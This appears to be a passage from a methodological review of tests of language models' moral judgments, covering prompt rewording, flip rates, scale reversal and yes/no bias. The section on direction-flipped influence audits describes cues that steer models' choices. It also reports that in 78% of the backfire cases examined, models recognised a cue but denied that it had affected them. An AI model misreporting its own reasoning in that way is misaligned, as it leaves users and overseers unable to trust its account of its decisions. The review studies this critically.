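Taking a vote does not solve the problem, because the majority's answers can be inconsistent even when each annotator's are consistent. Suppose three annotators agree that a nurse should report a colleague's mistake if, and only if, it was serious and the colleague was to blame. Ana thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the mistake was serious but the colleague was not to blame, and Chloe thinks the colleague was to blame but the mistake was trivial. Two of the three therefore think the mistake was serious, and two think the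 colleague was to blame, but two also oppose reporting. An answer key made from these votes would contradict the principle that all three accept.

However, the objection only affects tests that grade whether a model is right. A survey of political attitudes can be valid without settling which party deserves to win, because it measures what respondents believe. Similarly, researchers can use convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence to disprove a claim that a model puts loyalty before honesty, without deciding which value should come first.

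A test can also measure how well models agree with people on dilemmas that divide them, provided it records the range of human judgments instead of one "correct" verdict per dilemma. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real-life dilemmas with people's. The models matched people well when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models failed to reproduce the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

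Grading a model's moral judgments as right or wrong requires a standard. Researchers can take one from a moral theory, for example by checking whether the model's conclusions follow from utilitarian principles. A model that passes this test can apply utilitarianism, but its answers may still be wrong if utilitarianism is false.

Snoswell and colleagues propose a standard of reasonableness instead. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Deciding where the acceptable range ends is still a moral decision, but a much less controversial one than choosing a single correct verdict. For example, people who disagree about whether the narrator was rude about the Earl Grey can agree that the girlfriend does not deserve to be punished for drinking it.

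Tests that change irrelevant details depend on moral assumptions too. Hardly anyone will dispute that the day of the week makes no difference to how wrong a lie is. People are more likely to disagree about whether it matters that the person lying is a parent, a doctor or a foreigner, and the answer may vary between cultures. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global effort to develop culturally specific tests may be necessary.

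For dilemmas that divide reasonable people, an accuracy score measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Kilov and colleagues compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. A proof can expose those mistakes, but only another moral argument can challenge the answer key to a contested dilemma, and a benchmark score cannot replace that argument.

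## How much do a model's verdicts change when the question is put differently?

Lin begins *From Prompts to Constructs* with a case in which a model's moral verdicts depended on how the testers had labeled the options.

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which members of the public decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned its dilemmas into text and gave up to 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2. In one dilemma, the car either drives on and kills three elderly pedestrians crossing on red (Case 1) or swerves into a barrier and kills its three passengers (Case 2). Takemoto always asked the models which case was "better for autonomous driving". Because the scenarios varied at random, Takemoto could estimate how much each attribute, such as being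 young, changed a group's chance of being spared. Most of the models favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* later applied the same analysis to many more models, including Claude and Gemini.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the Llama 2 results almost exactly. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. The reversal reflected a bias toward one option rather than a change of values. With the new labels, the model's valid answers were almost always "(B)", and the program that generated the scenarios had not spread the attributes evenly over the two options. In the scenarios about group size, choosing the first option spared the larger group 6,256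 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always picked the first option would therefore appear to favor the larger group in 75% of these scenarios, and one that always picked the second would appear to favor the smaller group in 75%.

After balancing the scenarios, Oh and Demberg tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, changed 16% of its answers on average when the options kept their "Case" labels and 25% when they were labeled with letters. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of the scenarios. Some of these changes are sampling noise, because the temperature was 0.6, and there is no figure for how often the answers change when the original prompt is rerun. But the model could clearly follow the instructions, since it was right 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with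 letters when the choice was only between killing pedestrians and sparing them.

The instability also depended on how the two groups differed. For scenarios in which they differed in only one of the main attributes, Oh and Demberg compared three answers and counted a flip unless all three matched. Choosing at random would produce a flip 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, flipped in 70% of the scenarios about gender, but in 22% of those about group size and 16% of those about humans and pets. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in such dilemmas, but these numbers better support the narrower conclusion that the largest model had fairly stable preferences for humans and for larger groups, and almost none between men and women. A person who values men and women equally would also have to choose arbitrarily if forced to pick.

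Oh and Demberg tried the reworded prompts only on open-weight models. Lin's summary moves directly from GPT models to the reversal, so readers could wrongly think that GPT's preferences had reversed. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), a separate study, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred to save fewer characters, the opposite of Takemoto's result. That experiment used different scenario descriptions and a different system prompt, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

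### What a reworded prompt can test

Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. Llama 2's supposed preferences under the letter labels are a clear example. To prevent such mistakes, Lin combines psychometrics with the methods experimenters use to justify causal claims, and argues that more ambitious claims should require more evidence.

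Someone who uses a model to sort forum posts by topic needs to show that the sorting is accurate and stays consistent when the prompt changes. A researcher who claims that the model itself favors larger groups also needs evidence of construct validity and must rule out incidental features of the prompt as the cause. A model used in place of human respondents must also reproduce the pattern of their answers. The most ambitious claim, that a model reveals how human moral thinking works, requires evidence about the model's internal processes.

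In this framework, rewording a prompt is both a test of parallel-forms reliability and an experiment on the effect of wording. Researchers can attribute a changed verdict to the wording only if nothing else changed, which is difficult to ensure with long, realistic stories.

### Rewriting 2,939 stories

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their Reddit stories from January to March 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 new versions of each:

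- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence.
- Six persuasion edits added a cue for or against the narrator, such as self-criticism, friends' support, or a remark that the other person always behaves like this.
- Two point-of-view edits removed Reddit's jargon. One kept the first person, and the other retold the story about "the main person".

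GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B made about 129,000 judgments of the edited stories. Gemini did not judge them, because models may favor text they wrote themselves.

The two reviewers who checked 100 of the edits agreed that the core conflict was intact. However, one reported unintended changes in 19 edits and the other in 8, and they agreed on which edits had them no more often than chance would predict. Some edits probably changed more than intended, but the check does not show how many.

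Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the way of asking. The standard prompt requested a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, and another moved the instructions to the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions. In the third, the model received only the story and replied in its own words. These are the shares of verdicts that changed, in percent:

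| Model | Noise floor | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view | Explanation first | System message | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 39.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 19.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 69.0 |
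| All models | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

### Are surface edits just noise?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise because the flip rate, 7.5%, is below the noise floor of 8.3%, but the two percentages measure different things. The noise floor is the share of original stories for which three runs did not all give the same verdict. A flip means that a single run on the edited story differs from the majority verdict of those three runs, which happens by chance less often than a disagreement among the three.

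Suppose a model gives one verdict on a story with probability p and the other with probability q = 1 − p. The probability that three runs do not all agree is 3pq. The probability that a fourth run differs from the majority of the first three is pq(1 + 4pq), which is between one-third and two-thirds of 3pq. The comparable noise floor is therefore between 2.8% and 5.5%, so surface edits do seem to change a few verdicts. For GPT-4.1, surface edits flip 7.3% of verdicts, which exceeds even the uncorrected floor of 3.9%.

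These edits were also very light, since Gemini was told to change no more than about a tenth of the text. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested heavier edits in a stock-trading scenario for AI agents, with 300 runs for each model and version. It reports effects as Cramér's V, which is 0 when the version makes no difference to the verdict and 1 when the version completely determines the verdict. The effect was between 0.11 and 0.16 for renaming the agent, its manager, its tools or the stock, between 0.20 and 0.25 for changing the company name or the formatting, and above 0.53 for rewording the prompts and messages. The flip rate for light edits is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a full paraphrase.

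### What changed in the point-of-view edits?

Point-of-view edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far above every estimate of the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative, but most of the effect doesn't require a change in perspective. The original posts were already in the first person, and the edit that kept the first person still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person edit.

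The original prompt asked whether the narrator was "the asshole" and offered Reddit's abbreviations as answers, but the prompts for the edited stories asked who was at fault or in the wrong and used different labels. A person can be at fault for forgetting a birthday without being an asshole, so some of the flips may be correct answers to a new question. In Lin's terms, this is a threat to internal validity. Testing the edited stories with the old labels, and the original stories with the new ones, would separate the effect of the edits from the effect of the labels.

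### Which stories flip?

Flips were most common where the model was already undecided. To measure indecision, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 original stories 15 times each and calculated the normalized entropy of the verdicts:

NE = −(1/log K) × Σ p_k log p_k

Here K is the number of possible verdicts (five), and p_k is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they divide equally among the five verdicts. A story with 12 verdicts of one kind and 3 of another scores 0.31.

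The paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between self-consistency and flipping. The results section gives a lower range, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, which is safer to use because that section explains the calculation. Even so, rerunning a prompt is an easy way to find stories on which a different wording is likely to change the verdict. The predicted chance of a flip was 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4.

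Verdicts that did not blame one person alone were especially likely to change. Edits flipped only 8.9% of verdicts against the other person. For verdicts that no one was at fault, van Nuenen and Sachdeva give a flip rate of 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another, both much higher. A low average flip rate can therefore hide frequent changes in the disputes where a user is most likely to want a second opinion.

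### Changing the instructions

Edited stories and altered instructions are also hard to compare because some verdicts are less stable than others. The flip rates for explanation first, system message and free text come from 100 unedited stories, selected so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were equally divided among blaming the narrator, the other person, everyone and no one. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other person, which is the most stable verdict. Verdicts on the selected stories were therefore easier to flip, so the 22.8% for putting the explanation first is not directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits. The results do show that the way of asking matters, since GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when identical instructions moved to the system message. They do not establish Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that it matters more than anything else they varied.

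A larger comparison used 1,200 versions of the stories, of which 1,100 were edited. The prompts with fixed answer options agreed on 67.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.55. Solving the formula for kappa for the agreement expected by chance gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.676 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.28

If the prompts had produced verdicts at random, at the same overall rates, they would have agreed about 28% of the time. Their actual agreement was 39.6 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 72, which gives a kappa of 0.55.

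Verdicts changed most when the models replied in free text. The share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of the replies contained no verdict, although the posts normally end by asking for one. The models mostly offered support and practical advice instead.

However, part of the 55% flip rate is coding error. Two people sorted a sample of the replies into the five verdicts and reached a kappa of only 0.57. GPT-4.1-mini, which sorted all the replies, disagreed with each person on roughly half of the sample. Coding this unreliable would have produced many apparent flips even if the models had never changed their verdicts. The sample had a larger share of ambiguous replies than the full set, so the overall error rate is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

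The coding was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. The two human coders reached a kappa of 0.76, and GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. Among the free-text flips that changed the answer to this question, 775 went from blaming the narrator to not blaming them, and 100 went the other way. Random coding errors would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, so the models probably do blame narrators less when they aren't given a list of verdicts.

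### Does reasoning help?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether models that reason before answering depend less on the layout of the prompt, using the three prompts that had fixed answer options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three for 67.8% of the story versions without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's figures were 58.6% for V3 and 61.3% for R1, the reasoning model built on it. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, against 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but these models differ in more than reasoning.

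When the models checked or reconsidered their conclusions under all three prompts, their verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never did so. Difficult stories probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, so the gap doesn't show that checking makes verdicts less stable.

Newer models tend to reach the same verdict with and without reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared majority verdicts from three runs with reasoning and three without. Reasoning changed 1% of the verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models chose between only two verdicts, which leaves less room for change than Reddit's five. The comparison also doesn't show whether reasoning makes verdicts less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

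### Which changes should a good judge ignore?

A reversed verdict is a mistake only if the change to the question should not have mattered. The weather on the day of an argument and the position of the instructions can safely be treated as irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places an unrelated passage or image before the dilemma, which is also fairly safe to treat as irrelevant.

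Other edits are harder to classify. In one surface edit, Gemini removed an opening sentence that gave the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. Gemini was supposed to remove only background, but the story was about body image, so the narrator's weight might well affect how a remark comes across.

Persuasion edits often add evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" suggests that the behavior was not a momentary lapse, so a judge could reasonably become harsher. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence because friends hear only one side, though they may know the people involved. Remarks like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. A judge who never responded to such testimony would be ignoring information, so the 10.8% flip rate for persuasion edits is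 not an error rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also distinguish new evidence from rhetoric and acknowledge that the edits mix the two.

The Earl Grey story is a difficult case. When the narrator's closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here" and the events stayed the same, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. One could argue that the narrator's opinion of the incident is not evidence about it, or that someone who has upset a partner and feels no doubt is behaving worse than someone who wonders about it. Counting the switch as an error means taking a side in this moral disagreement.

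A model's verdict may also depend on whether it explains its reasons before or after giving the verdict. People sometimes change their minds when they have to give reasons, and they usually consider the change an improvement. If the two orders produce different verdicts, at least one is an unreliable summary of the model's view, but the difference doesn't show which.

### Pushing in both directions

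A flip rate also does not show the direction of the change. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) presented each choice without a cue, with a cue favoring one option, and with a matching cue favoring the other. In their main task, a model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. A typical cue was a sentence stating the user's personal preference for one group. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning. They also adapted BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts between values.

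The cues changed how often models chose an option by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Rerunning the prompts without cues changed the rates by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time without a cue and 2% or 95% of the time after one sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would do.

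Asking models to favor each group in turn revealed differences that did not appear in the ordinary scores. Suppose a model saves men and women equally often, but a request to favor men has a large effect and a request to favor women has almost none. The model would appear neutral on an ordinary test. Blandfort and colleagues found a significant asymmetry in 44.4% of the apparently neutral conditions in the life-saving task and 39.3% of those on BBQ. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered these figures to 43.0% and 28.6%.

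Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. These backfires made up 17.7% of the significant effects in the life-saving task and 10.5% on BBQ, but almost none on DailyDilemmas. The model's reasoning in these cases often mentioned fairness or discrimination, which suggests that it was resisting pressure. However, in 78% of the backfires examined in a follow-up, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Simple flip rates count verdicts changed by resistance in the same way as verdicts changed by obedience.

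In the life-saving task, reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure, such as emotional appeals and the user's stated preference, by about 65%. But it more than tripled the effect of showing the model three examples in which one group was always saved, apparently because models treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule.

Blandfort and colleagues do not treat every shift as a defect. On BBQ, models tended to associate negative traits with poor people, but cues against this stereotype had a larger effect than cues supporting it. That asymmetry may be preferable to being equally susceptible to both kinds of cue.

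### Turning the scale around

Questionnaires allow a simpler test, because reversing a numbered scale should not change anyone's opinion. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six open-weight models. Normally 1 meant the least agreement or relevance and 6 the most. In the reversed version, 1 meant the most, and the researchers subtracted each answer from 7 before scoring to restore the usual order. They read the probabilities of the six digits directly from each model, so rerunning the same prompt would give the same result and retest reliability would look perfect.

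The questionnaire includes two control items with obvious answers to catch inattentive respondents. Three models failed this check even on the normal scale, although their flat answers produced averages close to those of 1,282 Norwegians. Qwen3-8B had a 99% probability of passing on the normal scale but only 30% on the reversed one. It seems to have responded to the digits rather than their meaning.

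Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed in both directions, but their moral profiles still changed. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each profile was from the Norwegian average with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x contains the model's five foundation scores, μ the human averages, and Σ the variances and covariances of the human scores. A difference counts for less if people themselves vary a lot in that direction. Reversing the scale reduced the distance from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Depending on the scale, a researcher could therefore report either of two quite different degrees of similarity to Norwegians. Andersen and Dichas average the two results, which removes the bias only if it is equally strong in both directions.

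Telling Qwen3-8B to answer as an ordinary Norwegian raised its probability of passing on the reversed scale from about 30% to 98%. The persona changed this model's moral profile and also determined whether it responded to the meaning of the scale at all. The study is small, and its largest model has only 14 billion parameters, so much larger models may not make the same mistake. But the test takes little enough work to include in any questionnaire study.

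### What a low flip rate is worth

A low flip rate shows that a particular change made little difference to one model's verdicts on one set of stories. The rate can be low even if the verdicts don't depend on the stories. Suppose a model chooses its verdicts at random, blaming the other person 90% of the time and the narrator 10% of the time. Its verdicts on two versions of a story will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, which is lower than the 24.3% for the point-of-view edits. Researchers therefore need to report how often each verdict occurs and a noise floor calculated in the same way as the flip rate.

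Tests also need changes that *should* affect the verdict, as Haas and colleagues recommend. For example, one version of the Earl Grey story could change the weather, which shouldn't matter, and another could have the narrator pretend to agree and secretly serve decaffeinated tea. If 5% of verdicts change after edits like the first and 6% after edits like the second, the model is stable because it hardly responds to either kind of edit. If the figures are 5% and 80%, there is good evidence that it responds to the deception. It could still consistently give deception too much or too little weight, whatever the wording.

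## Can a model's judgment be separated from the form of the answer?

Someone who approves of a decision should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?", but language models often answer no to both. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported this yes–no bias in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, along with a bias toward inaction. In their first study, models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas, and the models favored inaction more strongly than the people did. The two biases are easy to confuse because a model that answers no to "Should the doctor intervene?" could prefer either inaction or the word "no".

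A second study, with 490 people, found both biases. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer no, while the human participants did not. The models' decisions therefore depended on how the question was phrased, even when the physical action stayed the same. A model with this bias will look strict if a questionnaire asks only whether it approves, and permissive if asked only whether it opposes.

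Moral caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because similar biases appear in tasks unrelated to morality. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had models classify legal texts. Rephrasing a neutral choice between A and B as an English yes/no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias toward "no" in every model tested on yes/no datasets, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes". According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues suspect that the bias in moral dilemmas comes from fine-tuning, the further training that companies use to make a chatbot behave well.

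### One flipped question, three possible causes

Suppose a dilemma asks whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to protect someone else. A model answers no to "Do you approve of breaking the confidence? Answer yes or no", and also answers no when "oppose" replaces "approve". From these two answers alone, a tester can't tell whether the model avoids affirming things, favors the word "no", or favors the last option. Alternating the order of the options would cancel a preference for the last one, and replacing the words with letters would remove a preference for "no", but neither would correct a reluctance to affirm.

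In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed tests to separate these causes. The tests use 20 dilemmas, nearly all of them word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma offers a cost–benefit course, which means doing harm or breaking a moral rule for the greater good, and a course that follows the rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were tested in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

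### Estimating the stance without yes or no

Huang first estimates where a model stands on each dilemma without asking a yes/no question. The model rates how morally acceptable the cost–benefit course is, and in a separate conversation it rates the alternative. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the stance is

θ = average rating of the cost–benefit course − average rating of the rule course

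A model that gives the cost–benefit course 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4 out of 10 has a θ of 0.3. θ ranges from −1 to 1, and at 0 the model favors neither course.

Each average covers 12 versions of the question. The versions use two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100) and three wordings (whether the course of action is acceptable, whether it is right, and whether one should take it). High numbers mean disapproval in half of the versions, so a habit of picking high numbers cancels out in the average.

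The stance estimates were fairly reliable. Equivalent versions of the question typically gave values of θ that differed by about 0.14, while the dilemmas in every configuration were spread over at least 1.35 of the 2 available points. Differences between dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of the variance, and this share is a true reliability coefficient for telling the dilemmas apart. Rerunning the same prompts would have missed most of the variation between versions, because in the typical configuration about 90% of it came from the wording and the scale and only about 10% from chance differences between runs.

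### Separating the stance from the pull of the form

The yes/no questions come in pairs. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when "yes" endorses it, as in "Do you approve?". Let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" does, as in "Do you oppose?". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z is the stance, and b is the effect of the form. Suppose the model says yes to "approve" 90% of the time and no to "oppose" 50% of the time. Then z = 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, and b = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The model moderately favors the cost–benefit course, and it is also biased toward answering "yes". Asking only the "approve" question would have made it look strongly in favor, and asking only the "oppose" question would have made it look undecided.

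More simply, b is twice the amount by which the overall share of yes answers exceeds one half. A consistent respondent says yes to exactly half the questions, whatever their opinion. This model says yes to 90% of the "approve" questions and 50% of the "oppose" questions, or 70% overall, so its b is 0.4. A model that always says no has a b of −1 and a z of 0.

To separate the word from its position, Huang asks every pair with "yes or no" and again with "no or yes":

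word = ½(b with yes first + b with no first)

position = ½(b with yes first − b with no first)

The two parts add up to b when yes comes first, the contrast that an ordinary test with one flipped question would measure. Each dilemma has twelve differently worded pairs, so the result does not depend on a single phrasing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest contrast, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from position. It favored both the word "no" and whichever option came last. When "no" came first, these two biases opposed each other and the contrast shrank to about −0.48. The model answered yes about 5% of the time when "yes" came first and about 26% of the time when "yes" came last.

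The exact size of these effects is uncertain because many of the model's replies did not fit the required format. Huang's program could read at least 96% of the replies when "yes" came first, but only 56% when the question used "oppose" and "no" came first. Only 43% of the sets of four matched questions had readable answers to all four.

### Replacing yes and no with letters

The word score still combines two things, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmation. Huang therefore tells the model to answer with a letter, such as A for yes and B for no. Huang independently varies the verb (approve or oppose), which letter means yes, and which option comes first, producing eight versions of each question.

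Across all eight, a preference for the letter A or for the first option leads to yes as often as no, so it cancels out. The model's stance also cancels out, because a consistent model affirms one verb and rejects the other. If the model still chooses the letter that means yes more than half the time, it has what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for answering yes regardless of the question.

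| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yes/no contrast | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

When the answers were labeled with letters, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna chose the affirmative one about 71% of the time, which gives a verdict attachment of +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). The result was similar with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). An ordinary flipped-question test would miss this bias, which is Luna's largest, and would rank Luna among the least biased models because its contrast of −0.08 is not distinguishable from zero.

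The letters also help to answer the objection that saying no to both questions is not always a sign of yes–no bias, because a person can neither approve nor oppose. If Sonnet 4.5 had said no because it was neutral, it should also have chosen the letter for no in both cases, and its verdict attachment would have been strongly negative. Its verdict attachment was close to zero, although the incomplete replies reduced this comparison to 11 dilemmas.

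### Is Luna's bias really hidden?

Huang describes the affirmative bias as a component that the yes/no format hides. If so, something must cancel the bias when Luna answers in words. If the pulls add up, cancelling it would take a pull toward the word "no" of about −0.45. But when Huang used "I do" and "I do not" as labels, Luna's pull was toward "I do" (+0.29).

The bias may instead arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a code. If so, Luna's ordinary yes/no answers would contain no hidden bias, and a tester who switched to letters to avoid the yes–no bias would introduce a new one. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

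The bias also depends on how the tester reverses the question. Huang normally changed only one word, from "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up closer to the method of Cheung and colleagues, Huang instead asked about the opposite course of action. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the pull of the word in the yes/no questions grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Luna's tendency to affirm therefore depends on how the question is asked and is not a general trait of the model.

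Every configuration in the panel had at least one bias component whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 20 of the 23 still had one larger than 0.05 after a correction for the number of tests. Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not reliably remove them. Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 when it could think before answering. As Luna's reasoning effort rose from none to low to high, its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22, while its ordinary contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A tester who looked only at the ordinary contrast would have missed the effect of reasoning on Luna.

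### How firm stances hide susceptibility

A model can also appear unbiased because the dilemmas are too easy for it. To account for this, Huang fits a logistic model to each configuration:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The parameter m, susceptibility, measures how far the form of the question shifts the model, in the same units as θ. The parameter s measures how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. With a small s, the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other near θ = 0, while with a large s it gives a mix of both answers over a wide range of θ.

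Suppose that m = 0.2 and s = 0.1:

| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but the visible bias almost disappears when the model has a firm stance. At θ = 0.8, the form of the answer shifts the model to 0.6 or 1.0, and it gives the same answer at either value. This would also explain why rewording the Reddit stories mostly changed verdicts on which the models were already divided.

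A yes/no contrast near zero is stronger evidence that a model is insensitive to the words when many of its dilemmas were close enough to a tie for a bias to show. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a contrast of +0.01, and 17 of its 18 dilemmas were that close. Its estimated susceptibility to the word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09. This is reasonable evidence that "yes" and "no" have little effect on its answers, although with letters it had a verdict attachment of +0.22. Gemini 3 Flash had a contrast of −0.02, but only three of its dilemmas were near a tie, so its low contrast is little evidence of how it would answer questions on which it was undecided.

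Huang tested the logistic model by predicting how Claude Haiku 4.5 would respond to ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before looking at any of the yes/no answers. The predicted average pull was −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, and the observed averages were −0.49 and −0.32. These averages are close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas correlated with the results at only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas (−0.33) would have been more accurate. The logistic model convincingly explains why easy dilemmas hide bias, but it cannot yet dependably correct the answer to a particular question.

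### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang's final method removes the answer format. The prompt presents the dilemma and tells the model that it must decide, and the model states in its own words what it would do. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then classify each reply as choosing the cost-benefit course, the rule course, or neither. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite choices to the same reply.

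The replies were easier to classify than those in the experiment with Reddit stories because there were only two courses of action and the prompt required a decision. Huang's method removes the answer code but still forces a choice, so it can't show whether a model would give a verdict to a user who only described the problem.

Huang compared free-text decisions with the graded scale in 21 configurations. The correlation across the dilemmas was typically 0.87 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. The free-text decisions also had a median correlation of 0.87 with z, the stance from the balanced yes/no questions. Balancing therefore usually recovers a stance even when single answers are biased. It works less well when the bias is extreme, because a model that answers no to every question has a z of 0 on every dilemma. For Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, the correlation between free text and z was only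 0.70.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) extended the comparison to six languages and up to 105 short stories about acceptable, debatable and wrong behavior. Four of the eight models were new. For plain questions, the models' answers in free sentences correlated at 0.92 with their choices between two lettered statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". The models still said "no" too often in every language. The average bias was equivalent to a b of −0.22, or saying yes 39% of the time instead of 50%.

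Negative questions such as "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" caused a different problem. English speakers who disagree can answer either "yes" or "no", and a Japanese speaker would normally use the word for "yes". Huang and colleagues had models begin with yes or no and complete the sentence. They then compared a fixed rule, which counted "yes" as agreement, with another model's interpretation of the whole sentence. The two conflicted in 31.3% of replies to negative questions but only 3.3% of replies to plain ones. The judgments in the full sentences stayed close to those in free-text answers, with a correlation of 0.94. A program that recorded only the opening word would have reported a different use of "yes" as a change of moral opinion.

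### How strong is the evidence from agreement?

Ratings, balanced yes/no questions and free text have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it unlikely that Huang's stance scores are merely a product of one answer format. The 1.35 million trials make the estimate for each dilemma precise, but no comparison uses more than 18 dilemmas, so the evidence is narrower than the number of trials might suggest. In Huang's simulation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

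A correlation of 0.87 is also less impressive when all models tend to order the dilemmas in the same way. On the graded scale, the median correlation between two configurations was about 0.84. Some pairs were the same model with different reasoning settings, which raises the figure, but most were different models. Much of the agreement between methods could therefore come from features of the dilemmas that almost every model responds to.

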